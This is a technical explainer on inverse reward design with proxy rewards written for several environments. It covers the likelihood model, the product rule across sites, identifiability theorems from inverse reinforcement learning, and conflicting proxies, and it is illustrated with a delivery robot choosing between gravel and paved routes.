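# Inferring one true reward from proxy rewards written for different environments

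## Why a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants

A reward function assigns a number to each thing a robot or other artificial agent might do, and the agent's software searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Engineers use reward functions to specify tasks in robot planning and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Inverse reward design (IRD) is a statistical inference method for cases where the engineer has probably got the function partly wrong. It uses the written reward function and the setting it was written for to infer a probability distribution over the reward functions the engineer may have meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for a single written reward. Multi-environment inverse reward design extends it to a designer who has written several, one for each setting.

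### A delivery robot

Suppose a company's robot carries parcels from a van to a customer's door, and an engineer tunes it at one site after another. Each site is an *environment*, which is a decision problem with states (where the robot can be), actions (which way it can turn) and dynamics (where each turn takes it), but no reward. Sites the engineer has looked at are training environments, and sites the robot encounters later are test environments. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and following it takes the robot along a path.

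The reward is a weighted sum of features. A *feature* is a measured property of a path, such as metres of gravel, and its *weight* is the reward that each unit adds or removes. If $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of path $\xi$ and $w$ lists the weights, the reward of the path is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. For the delivery robot, the features are metres driven, metres of gravel and metres of ice. When chance affects the route, one policy can produce many paths, so the useful quantity is the policy's *feature expectations*. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) defines these as the expected feature counts of an agent that follows the policy.

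The first site is a business park in July. The robot can reach the door by a 60-metre paved route or a 40-metre shortcut that includes 20 metres of gravel. The engineer starts with a weight of −1 per metre driven. The robot takes the shortcut and jams its wheels. She adds −2 per metre of gravel, so the shortcut now scores −80 and the paved route −60. The robot then takes the paved route, and she moves on to the next job.

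The reward she wrote is a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the function that expresses what she wants at every site, and she never writes it down. Any gravel weight below −1 sends the robot along the paved route, so she could have written −1.1 or −50 instead of −2. Ice has a weight of zero because there was none at the site and she didn't think of it.

People ordinarily tune a reward by watching what the system does and correcting the mistakes they see. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an assistant that buys plane tickets. She penalises price, sees the assistant choose a flight with a layover, penalises stops as well, and gets the flight she wanted. She would also pay three dollars to avoid an overnight flight, but the assistant never wrongly picked one while she was watching, so she didn't add a penalty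 for it. The next ticket the assistant buys is for an overnight flight.

### The likelihood

IRD assumes that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that trial and error makes this plausible, since a designer who keeps adjusting the proxy until the behaviour looks right has checked the behaviour only in that environment.

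Write $\tilde w$ for the proxy's weights, $\tilde M$ for the training environment, and $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ for the feature expectations of an agent that plans with $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. If the true weights are $w$, the true reward of that behaviour is $w^\top\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$, and the model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(w')\big)\, dw'.$$

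The integral runs over every proxy $w'$ the designer might have written. The number $\beta$ is the *designer rationality*. At $\beta=0$ she picks proxies at random, so her choice carries no information about the true reward. When $\beta$ is large, she almost always picks a proxy that produces the best available behaviour.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a reason for the exponential form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat writing a proxy as one case of a general pattern, in which a person picks from a set of options that each stand for some robot behaviour. Here the options are all the proxies the designer could have written, and each stands for the paths it produces in training. The exponential is the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a chooser who, on average, gets within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best reward, and a wider margin means a smaller $\beta$.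 In the limit of perfect rationality, the chosen proxy's behaviour must score at least as high under the true reward as the behaviour of every alternative. For the business park, with the weight on distance fixed at −1, this means the true gravel weight is −1 or lower.

Recent work still uses both halves of this model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the choice rule to six kinds of human feedback. *RDA* (2026) defines reward design as the search for a reward whose learned policy behaves well in a given environment, although it scores that behavior against an instruction instead of a hidden true reward.

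To get from the likelihood to a belief about the true reward, Bayes' rule multiplies by a prior, $P(w)$, which holds whatever one believed about the weights beforehand:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w).$$

The result is the *posterior*, which can be computed by hand for the business park. Suppose the weight on distance is fixed at −1, the written and true gravel weights can each be 0, −2, −4 or −6, the four true values have equal prior probability, and $\beta = 0.1$. The engineer wrote a gravel weight of −2. Three of the four possible proxies lead to the paved route.

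| True gravel weight | True reward, paved | True reward, shortcut | Likelihood of the proxy −2 | Posterior | Posterior, demonstration approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | −40 | 0.096 | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| −2 | −60 | −80 | 0.319 | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| −4 | −60 | −120 | 0.333 | 30.8% | 31.9% |
| −6 | −60 | −160 | 0.333 | 30.8% | 31.9% |

(The last column is for a shortcut described below.) The engineer wrote −2, but −2 isn't the most probable value. We can infer that avoiding gravel is worth a 20-metre detour, but almost nothing about how much worse gravel might be. The values −4 and −6 are slightly more probable because somebody who hates gravel is a little less likely to let the robot onto it by mistake.

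### The cost of the normalising constant

The denominator $\tilde Z(w)$ is hard to compute. It depends on $w$, so it doesn't cancel when we compare two candidate true rewards. With real-valued weights, it is an integral over infinitely many proxies, and evaluating the integrand at a single proxy requires solving a planning problem to find what the robot would do in $\tilde M$ if it had that reward. Statisticians call such likelihoods doubly intractable.

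Bayes' rule has a second normalising constant, which makes the posterior sum to one and is easy to confuse with the first. In the NIPS reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), one referee mixed them up and feared "substantial confusion" at the core of the idea, but raised the score after the authors clarified the notation. Mindermann and colleagues distinguish the constant over true rewards, which needs no planning, from the constant over proxies. The latter needs a plan for each proxy, but one can store the resulting paths and score them again under every candidate true reward.

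Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways round the expense. One replaces the integral with a finite sample of proxies $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and adds the behaviour that would be optimal for the candidate $w$ itself. The formula as printed in 2017 lacks an exponential in that extra term; Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives it correctly:

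$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_w) + \sum_i \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_i),$$

where $\phi_w$ and $\phi_i$ are the feature totals from optimising $w$ and $w_i$. The extra term helps because the largest member of a sum of exponentials tends to dominate it, and $\phi_w$ is by definition the largest.

The other way is to forget about alternative proxies and compare the robot's behaviour with every path it could have taken:

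$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\Big(\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}}\; P(w).$$

The expression above can be interpreted through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. In the maximum-entropy form, each demonstrated path $\xi$ has likelihood $\exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))$ divided by the integral of that quantity over all paths. Multiplying the likelihoods of $\beta$ demonstrations whose features average $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ gives the expression above, apart from the prior. So the robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training, then learns as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times. A more trusted designer counts as having given more demonstrations.

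In the business park the approximation puts 4.3% on a gravel weight of zero, against 8.9% for the exact model. The gap comes from the denominators. The exact one counts the paved route three times, because three proxies lead to it, and the approximate one counts each route once. So the exact posterior depends on which proxies one supposes the designer might have written, which nobody knows very well, and the approximation does away with that question at the price of a different answer. In this example the difference is harmless. (A tenth of a demonstration is an odd thing to have, but $\beta$ only has meaning relative to the units of reward, and here a unit is one metre of driving.)

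### Why ice keeps its prior

The true weights enter the exact likelihood only through products of the form $w^\top\tilde\phi(w')$, the true reward of the behaviour that some proxy $w'$ produces in training. Every path at the business park crosses zero metres of ice, so the ice term in each product is the true ice weight times zero. The true ice weight therefore affects neither the numerator nor $\tilde Z(w)$, and the likelihood is the same whether that weight is −1,000, zero or +1,000.

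The weight the engineer wrote for ice also has no effect on the inference, for a separate reason. A written weight affects the likelihood only by changing what the robot does in training, and a weight on ice can't change what the robot does where there is no ice. IRD therefore ignores her accidental zero, which is the method's appeal. A robot that took the zero literally would cross a frozen car park. Under IRD, the ice weight keeps the distribution it had before she wrote anything, provided the prior treats the weights as independent. If the prior links them, for example because slippery surfaces tend to be bad together, evidence about gravel can shift beliefs about ice. In the paper's Lavaland simulations, a robot whose training map has no lava later avoids lava because IRD doesn't treat the written lava weight as evidence.

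The same algebra also applies to some features that were present in training. Suppose we change the true weights by a vector $v$ such that $v^\top\tilde\phi(w')$ equals the same constant $c$ for every proxy $w'$. Then the numerator and every term of the denominator gain a factor $e^{\beta c}$, so the likelihood doesn't change. For an unseen feature, $c$ is zero. If every route to the door crosses the same five-metre ramp, changing the weight on ramps doesn't affect the likelihood either, even though the robot drove over the ramp on every run. And if two sensors always agreed in training, weight can move from one sensor's reading to the other's without changing the likelihood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a closely related result, that adding a constant to the features of the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged.

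This flatness has a drawback that gets little discussion in the paper. A more careful engineer might think of winter and write −1,000 per metre of ice, even though she is writing the reward in July. The model discards her −1,000 just as it discards the other engineer's zero, because it gives equal belief to two rewards that produce the same training behaviour, whichever one the designer wrote. That is right for numbers nobody thought about, but it also discards the foresight that designers sometimes put into their rewards.

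It also relies heavily on the prior, $P(w)$, which the same referee asked how to handle. For unseen features, the prior is the only source of information about the weights. Maximising expected reward amounts to planning with the average weights, so if the prior is symmetric around zero, the average ice weight is zero and the robot drives onto the ice just as the literal robot does. The wide distribution changes behaviour only if the planner takes its width into account, as in worst-case planning, where the robot picks the path whose lowest reward over the plausible weights is highest.

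### A theorem about proxies that ignore the environment

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic result about written rewards. It assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment. This appears to be the opposite of the assumption in IRD, where the likelihood of the proxy depends on the environment.

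Their agent learns its environment completely and then picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. The reward depends on outcomes alone, which is what "consequentialist" means here. They compare its performance with two baselines. One is the best that a policy can do when nobody chose it with any knowledge of the environment or the true reward; a humanoid robot with a random, untrained controller falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The other is what happens when a very capable agent optimises a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's, which they expect to be far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. Avoiding catastrophe then requires that

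$$\mathbb I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\Big).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent aiming at outcome $o$ can bring it about, averaged over environments. The other factor measures how far the threshold lies from $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$, the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises an unrelated one. The first factor appears because the designer can't know which outcomes will be possible in the environment. The proxy therefore has to rank a long list of safe outcomes, rather than pick out just one, so that at least one is attainable.

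Marklund and colleagues conclude that virtually any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, because preventing it would take an impractically large amount of information. They also prove that, no matter how few bits of information the designer supplies, some proxy does better than the harmless baseline if optimisation is suitably limited.

If an unrelated objective yields about 0.01, the threshold is 0.5 and the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the theorem's bound is about 2.3 million bits, or only some 290 kilobytes. The prohibitive figures, millions or billions of terabytes, come from supposing that it takes terabytes to specify one safe outcome, which requires safe outcomes to be almost inconceivably rare among all possible ones. They may be that rare, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem also assumes that the true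 rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one teaches nothing about another. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but this is still very different from a reward that is linear in a few known features, where three weights determine the value of every path the delivery robot will ever take. IRD needs so few numbers because it assumes the list of features is known, and a designer who can't list what matters still faces the harder problem.

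The two assumptions concern different environments, so both can hold if the training sites reveal nothing about the place of deployment. IRD assumes that the proxy is tied to the environment where the designer tuned it, while Marklund and colleagues assume that it is not tied to the environment where the agent ends up acting. Bayesian inference alone does not avoid the theorem. A robot that computes its posterior once and then maximises expected reward is optimising one fixed function, the posterior average, and the bound applies to that function wherever the theorem's conditions hold. Having more training environments that resemble the later ones would break those conditions. In Marklund and colleagues' theory, the designer fixes the reward once at the start, but they find it promising to keep revising the reward as the agent interacts with its environment and its designer.

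### Several sites, several proxies

An engineer who visits many sites could still write one reward for all of them, as is usual. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe how a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment breaks it in another, so the designer has to keep retuning the reward. Hadfield-Menell notes in his thesis that IRD requires correct incentives in only one decision problem. Ratner and colleagues extend this by letting the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. They then infer one true reward from the $N$ proxies written for environments $\tilde M_1,\dots,\tilde M_N$.

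The delivery robot's second site is a college, where the direct path is 100 metres long, including 20 metres of gravel, and the paved route is 300 metres. The engineer starts afresh, writes −0.5 for gravel, sees the robot take the direct path, and is satisfied. The weights −2 and −0.5 contradict each other if each is taken as the true value, but they are compatible as evidence about it. If the designer is perfectly rational, the business park requires a true gravel weight of −1 or lower, and the college requires −10 or higher, since below −10 the paved route would be better. Any true weight from −10 to −1 fits both sites, even though that range excludes the −0.5 she wrote for the college.

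At the third site, the gravel route is 50 metres, again including 20 metres of gravel, and the paved route is 55. The designer writes a gravel weight of −0.1, which lets the robot drive over the gravel. That behaviour is best only if the true gravel weight is −0.25 or higher, but the evidence from the business park has ruled that out. She may have been in a hurry, or the gravel here may be fine and well rolled, which the robot has no feature for. The two proxies *conflict*, meaning that no candidate true reward makes both of them likely. The robot still needs some belief about gravel for a fourth site, and it has learned nothing about ice because all three visits were in summer.

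## Theory of multiplying the evidence from separate environments

The engineer has written gravel weights of −2, −0.5 and −0.1 for three sites, and the robot needs a single belief about gravel for the fourth. Ratner and colleagues use each proxy to compute a likelihood for every candidate true reward, then multiply these likelihoods together and by the prior to get the posterior. When the proxies are compatible, the product narrows down the true reward, and theorems about learning from behaviour show how fast that can happen. When they conflict, the product still yields a posterior, which is often narrow and gives no sign of the conflict.

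### From a chain of probabilities to a product

Let $\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N$ be the proxies for environments $\tilde M_1,\dots,\tilde M_N$. The ordinary rules of probability expand the posterior into a chain, in which each factor conditions on the proxies that follow it:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(\tilde w_1 \mid w, \tilde w_{2:N}, \tilde M_1)\,P(\tilde w_2 \mid w, \tilde w_{3:N}, \tilde M_2)\cdots P(\tilde w_N \mid w, \tilde M_N)\,P(w).$$

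The chain already contains one small assumption, that a proxy depends on its own environment and not on the others. The harder part is the conditioning on other proxies. For the delivery robot, the first factor is the probability that the engineer writes −2 at the business park, given her true reward and given that she writes −0.5 at the college and −0.1 at the third site. IRD has no model of that. Ratner and colleagues therefore assume that the proxies are conditionally independent given the true reward. In other words, the designer produces each proxy from the true reward and the environment in front of her, and her other proxies have no influence on it. The chain then collapses to

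$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i) \;=\; P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi_i\big)}{\tilde Z_i(w)},$$

where $\tilde\phi_i$ is the feature expectations of a robot that plans with $\tilde w_i$ in $\tilde M_i$. This is the product rule.

The assumption allows the proxies to resemble each other because one person writes them all with the same aim, but it rules out any other link between them. It fails if the engineer starts each site's proxy from the last site's numbers, or misjudges gravel in the same way at every site.

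A small rearrangement shows what the product measures. Let $\Delta_i(w)$ be the loss at site $i$ if $w$ is the true reward, meaning the best reward available there minus the reward of what the proxy makes the robot do. Dividing the top and bottom of each factor by the exponential of $\beta$ times the best reward gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{\exp\big(-\beta\sum_i \Delta_i(w)\big)}{\prod_i C_i(w)}.$$

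Here $C_i(w)$ is the integral of $\exp(-\beta\times\text{loss})$ over all the proxies the designer could have written for site $i$, so it is roughly the volume of proxies that would have performed about as well as the best one. The numerator adds up losses across sites, so a candidate reward scores poorly if the designer's proxies would have a large total loss were that reward the true one.

### The algorithm

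Ratner and colleagues can't compute the normalisers $\tilde Z_i(w)$ exactly, for the same reasons as with a single proxy, so they estimate them by sampling. The whole procedure is as follows.

1. Draw $K$ sets of proxy weights at random from the unit hypercube, so that each weight lies between 0 and 1 after rescaling. Plan with each set in every training environment, and store the resulting feature totals $\phi_{ik}$.
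2. For a candidate $w$, estimate each environment's normaliser as $\hat Z_i(w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_{ik})$.
3. Draw samples of $w$ with the Metropolis algorithm. From the current $w$, propose a nearby $w'$ and compute the ratio of their unnormalised posteriors. If the ratio is above one, move to $w'$; otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio. Over a long run, the sampler spends time at each $w$ in proportion to its posterior probability.
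4. Average the samples, and plan in the new environment with the average weights.

The first step takes nearly all the computation. Five environments and a thousand sampled proxies require 5,000 plans, after which the sampler only does arithmetic.

The estimate in step 2 leaves out the term that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add for the candidate's best behaviour. If $\beta$ is large and none of the $K$ samples does as well as the candidate's optimum, the estimated normaliser is too small and the likelihood too high. The error enters once per environment, so it can compound as the number of environments grows.

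Step 4 maximises expected reward because the reward is linear in the weights. Ratner and colleagues say this is simple but ignores the uncertainty in the posterior, and they mention risk-averse planning as an alternative.

### The product as a soft intersection

Ratner and colleagues define the *feasible set* of an environment as all the rewards that produce the desired path there, within some tolerance:

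$$\mathcal F_\epsilon(M,\xi)=\{\,w : d(\xi,\xi^*_w)\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the desired path, $\xi^*_w$ is the best path under $w$, and $d$ measures the distance between paths. On a grid, the paper sets $\epsilon=0$, so the paths must match exactly. The paper introduced the definition to grade how hard a set of environments is for study participants, but it also illustrates the product rule. At the business park, the feasible set is every gravel weight below −1, and at the college it is every weight above −10.

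Suppose $\beta$ grows without limit. If $w$ lies in the feasible set of site $i$, the loss is zero and the likelihood tends to the reciprocal of that set's volume, a constant across the set. If $w$ lies outside, the likelihood tends to zero. The product therefore vanishes everywhere except where all the feasible sets overlap, and the posterior is the prior restricted to that overlap. With a finite $\beta$, a candidate just outside one set keeps some probability.

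Two of the delivery sites illustrate this. Suppose the true gravel weight is 0, −5 or −15 with equal prior probability, the engineer can choose a proxy weight of 0, −0.5, −2 or −20, and $\beta$ is still 0.1.

| True gravel weight | Likelihood of −2 at the business park | Likelihood of −0.5 at the college | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.333 | 0.020 | 10.7% |
| −5 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 89.3% |
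| −15 | 0.500 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 0.01% |

Only −5 lies in both feasible sets. The other two values each fall outside one set, but by different amounts. If gravel were harmless, the engineer would have wasted 20 metres of driving at the business park, which is a plausible mistake. If the penalty for gravel were 15 per metre, her college proxy would have lost 100 units, and the product nearly rules that out.

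### When the intersection shrinks to one reward

Each site in the example offers two routes, so a proxy shows whether the true gravel weight is above or below a threshold. The threshold is minus the length of the detour divided by the metres of gravel avoided. A site with a 110-metre detour round 20 metres of gravel would have a threshold of −5.5 and would halve the remaining range. Ten halvings would leave an interval about 0.009 wide. If the thresholds fell at random across the range, the interval left after $N$ sites would shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$, and would be about 0.18 wide after a hundred sites.

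No finite number of these sites can narrow the possible weights to exactly one. If the true weight lies strictly between the thresholds, nearby weights do too, so they also remain possible. The same holds with many features, as long as the designer's preferred path is strictly better than the alternatives at every site.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version of this halving argument. They suppose that a learner watches an agent with a fixed unknown reward act optimally in one environment after another. For a reward $R$ that depends on the state, a known theorem says that a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

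$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

$P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, $P_\pi$ holds those under the policy, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The inequalities mean that switching to another action in any state does not increase the expected discounted reward. They are linear in $R$, so each environment confines the reward to a region with flat sides, and several environments confine it to the intersection of those regions.

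No experiment can remove all ambiguity about the reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change behaviour, and an agent with a constant reward could behave in any way. Amin and Singh set these cases aside as matters of representation and ask whether the learner can remove all other ambiguity.

A learner who can build any environment on the same $d$ states needs few environments to infer the reward. It first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and the learner finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in each remaining state, it offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the worst state and the best. It adjusts the odds by binary search, for all the states at once, to estimate each reward as a fraction of the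 distance from the worst reward to the best. The number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the precision, and is about 20 for 100 states and a precision of 0.01.

Real learners can't rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also study a learner who must choose from a fixed collection of environments. A greedy rule always picks the environment with the largest guaranteed cut in the volume of remaining rewards. It comes within $\epsilon$ of the best strategy for $n$ environments if it may use about $n\ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments, where $V$ bounds the starting volume. They tested an approximation of this rule on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best of many methods still misjudged some square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with greedy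 choice and 0.97 with the better of two random ways of choosing mazes, a level greedy choice reached after 16 mazes.

### Two environments can be enough if the agent is noisy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, get much more out of each environment by changing the assumption about the agent. Theirs maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action choices, so it tries every action sometimes and better actions more often. The learner knows the exact frequencies. In one environment, the rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ are

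$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s),$$

where $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $v$ is any function of the state. The function $v$ is the value the agent expects from each state onwards, and the policy doesn't reveal it. One free number per state remains, because the learner can't tell an action that pays now from one that leads somewhere good.

A second environment with different transitions gives a second expression for the same $f$. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state-action pair, with two unknowns per state. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, either the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant or no reward fits both.

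It is hard to tell by inspection whether two environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The test places the matrices $I-\gamma_1T^1_a$ and $I-\gamma_2T^2_a$ side by side for each action $a$, then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank $2|\mathcal S|-1$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. This is one less than the number of columns because the constant can't be identified. They drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states, and every pair had the required rank of 35.

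They also found that no number of environments is enough to identify the true reward if part of it depends only on a feature of the state that the agent can't influence, such as the wind. As with the ramp that every delivery route crosses, that part adds the same amount whatever the agent does, so no behaviour can reveal it.

Knowing the features makes the reward much easier to identify. One of Rolland and colleagues' test cases is an economic model of a firm that invests under productivity shocks it doesn't control. With an unrestricted reward over 400 states, the matrix has rank 552, but identification requires a rank of 799. When they restrict the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, two environments determine the weights exactly.

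A designer seldom needs the exact reward, though, because she only wants good behaviour at the next site. Rolland and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for this. If watching an expert in a third environment wouldn't narrow the reward further, then every reward that fits the first two environments already produces optimal behaviour in the third. In a 400-state grid with wind, they never identified the reward, but observing experts under four wind patterns was enough to plan optimally under others.

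The delivery robot can use the same idea. After the business park and the college, the gravel weight lies somewhere between −10 and −1. At a site where avoiding 20 metres of gravel takes a 300-metre detour, crossing the gravel is better under every weight in that range, so the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the choice of route. With a 60-metre detour, the better route depends on the weight.

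Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show a weakness of the rank condition with a two-state example. The true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions have no effect on where the agent goes. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. The rank condition holds however slight this effect is. But both experts are also very nearly optimal under the negative of the true reward, because their actions barely change which states they visit. A learner that settles for a nearly perfect fit can therefore recover a reward with the wrong sign, and optimizing that reward gives very bad results in a third environment where actions matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with angles that measure how different the transitions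 are, and they prove that two experts in sufficiently different environments give a reward that transfers to any transitions.

### Which assumptions carry over to proxies

These theorems concern observed behaviour, whereas a proxy is a list of numbers. An approximation from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues links the two by treating a proxy as $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training. Under this approximation, a designer who writes proxies for several sites resembles an expert whom the learner watches at several sites. Both settings need a single true reward that holds everywhere and dynamics that the learner knows. The picture of intersecting inequalities and the advice to choose sites where the answers would split the remaining rewards also carry over unchanged.

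The two-environment results don't carry over to proxy rewards in the same way, because they depend on exact action frequencies. The logarithm of a frequency gives an equation, while a preferred route gives only an inequality. A designer approves of the route she sees, but she doesn't adjust the weights until the robot takes the second-best route exactly 12% of the time. One could compute frequencies by planning with a proxy under entropy regularisation, but gravel weights of −2 and −50 would give quite different frequencies, and the engineer had no reason to prefer either weight. The frequencies would therefore include the accidental detail that IRD is designed to ignore. So two well-separated sites can't determine the true reward behind a pair of proxies. It is more realistic to model the evidence as a series of thresholds that slowly narrow the range of possible rewards.

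A learner can also infer too much from a proxy. Software can compute what the robot would do in every state, including corners of the car park that it never enters, but the designer checked only the paths she watched. Amin and Singh have a version of their setting in which the learner sees trajectories instead of whole policies, and this version fits proxies better.

These results still differ from the IRD setting in two ways. First, Cao et al. and Rolland et al. compare environments with the same states and actions, even in the theorem about features, whereas a business park and a college have different maps. With shared features, one can still intersect the inequalities across sites, but the rank test doesn't apply as it stands. Second, most of the theorems assume optimal experts, while IRD expects designers to make mistakes. The example of the reversed reward is a warning here, because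 a designer's proxy reveals very little at a training site where all routes score about the same.

### Choosing from the set when one reward can't be singled out

Planning requires choosing among the remaining rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups. Some use any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. Others choose the policy whose worst loss over the set is smallest, which can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. The rest minimise the average loss, which is the approach Lazzati and Metelli prefer.

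They prove that minimising the average loss over a set of rewards is the same as planning with the average reward, called the *centroid* of the set. Ratner and colleagues plan with the posterior mean, so their method is of this kind. With a flat prior and a very large $\beta$, their robot plans with the centroid of the intersection.

An average depends on how one weights the rewards in the set. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over a hypercube of rewards can make some policies more probable than others before any data arrive, because some policies are optimal for a larger volume of rewards. They replace the hypercube with a set that gives every policy of the relevant kind the same volume. For an expert who acts optimally, the centroid is then 1 for the action the expert took in each state it visited and 0 for the other actions in that state. For an entropy-regularised expert,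 it is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

These formulas cover one environment with a finite table of states, and the equal volumes may not hold in a different environment. The formulas therefore don't give the centroid for several delivery sites. A robot that uses them also tries to repeat the demonstrated actions in the states it recognises. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the agent did this even on a new grid where each arrow moved it the opposite way. That may be sensible when the learner knows nothing else, but it isn't what a designer wants from a robot on new terrain.

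The warning about uniform priors applies to the product rule, because two priors can each seem to express ignorance and still lead to different behaviour on the same evidence. After the first two sites, a prior that is flat in the gravel weight gives a mean of −5.5, while one that is flat in the logarithm of the weight's size gives about −3.9. At a site with a 90-metre detour round 20 metres of gravel, a robot using the first prior takes the detour, and a robot using the second drives over the gravel.

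### What happens when the proxies conflict

Because the first and third delivery sites conflict, every candidate has a loss at one or more sites. The weights between −1 and −0.25 have the smallest total loss, even though they get both of these sites wrong. As $\beta$ grows, the posterior concentrates on those weights.

Even the highest value of the unnormalised product is small, which is a warning that no candidate fits all the evidence well. Normalising removes this warning by dividing by the total. If two candidates have likelihoods of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$, the posterior gives them about 99% and 1%, just as it would if their likelihoods were 0.99 and 0.01. The posterior depends only on how candidates compare with each other, so its width doesn't show how well any of them fits. The Metropolis algorithm never computes the total, because each step uses a ratio in which the total cancels.

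A simple check is to compare the best candidate with random choice. If the engineer had picked both of her proxies in the table above at random from the four, the probability of that pair would be 0.0625. Under the best candidate it is 0.167, so a rational designer with one true reward explains her choices better than chance does. When proxies conflict badly, even the best candidate makes them less likely than random choice would. Ratner and colleagues don't discuss conflicting proxies or describe such a check.

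The delivery example fixes the weight on distance at −1. If the prior instead allows all the weights to shrink towards zero together, badly conflicting proxies can push the posterior towards a reward with weights near zero. A designer with that reward barely cares what the robot does, so all proxies are about equally likely, however much they contradict each other. This reward corresponds to the constant reward in Amin and Singh's analysis, which no experiment can exclude. The more likely explanation for the conflict is that the designer does care but made a mistake, or that the robot lacks a feature.

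A hard intersection makes the conflict visible. With distance fixed at −1, no gravel weight belongs to the feasible sets of all three sites. The theorem of Cao and colleagues can also reveal conflict, because one of its two outcomes is that no consistent reward exists. With more than two actions, their equations outnumber the unknowns, so two arbitrary policies will usually have no reward in common.

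Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show how to use hard intersections when demonstrators are imperfect. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far from optimal they may be, and the feasible set contains every reward under which all of them stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the declared limits are correct, the true reward stays in the set. Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can approach the one an ideal demonstrator would give, even if every real demonstrator is far from ideal, provided that their behaviour is varied enough.

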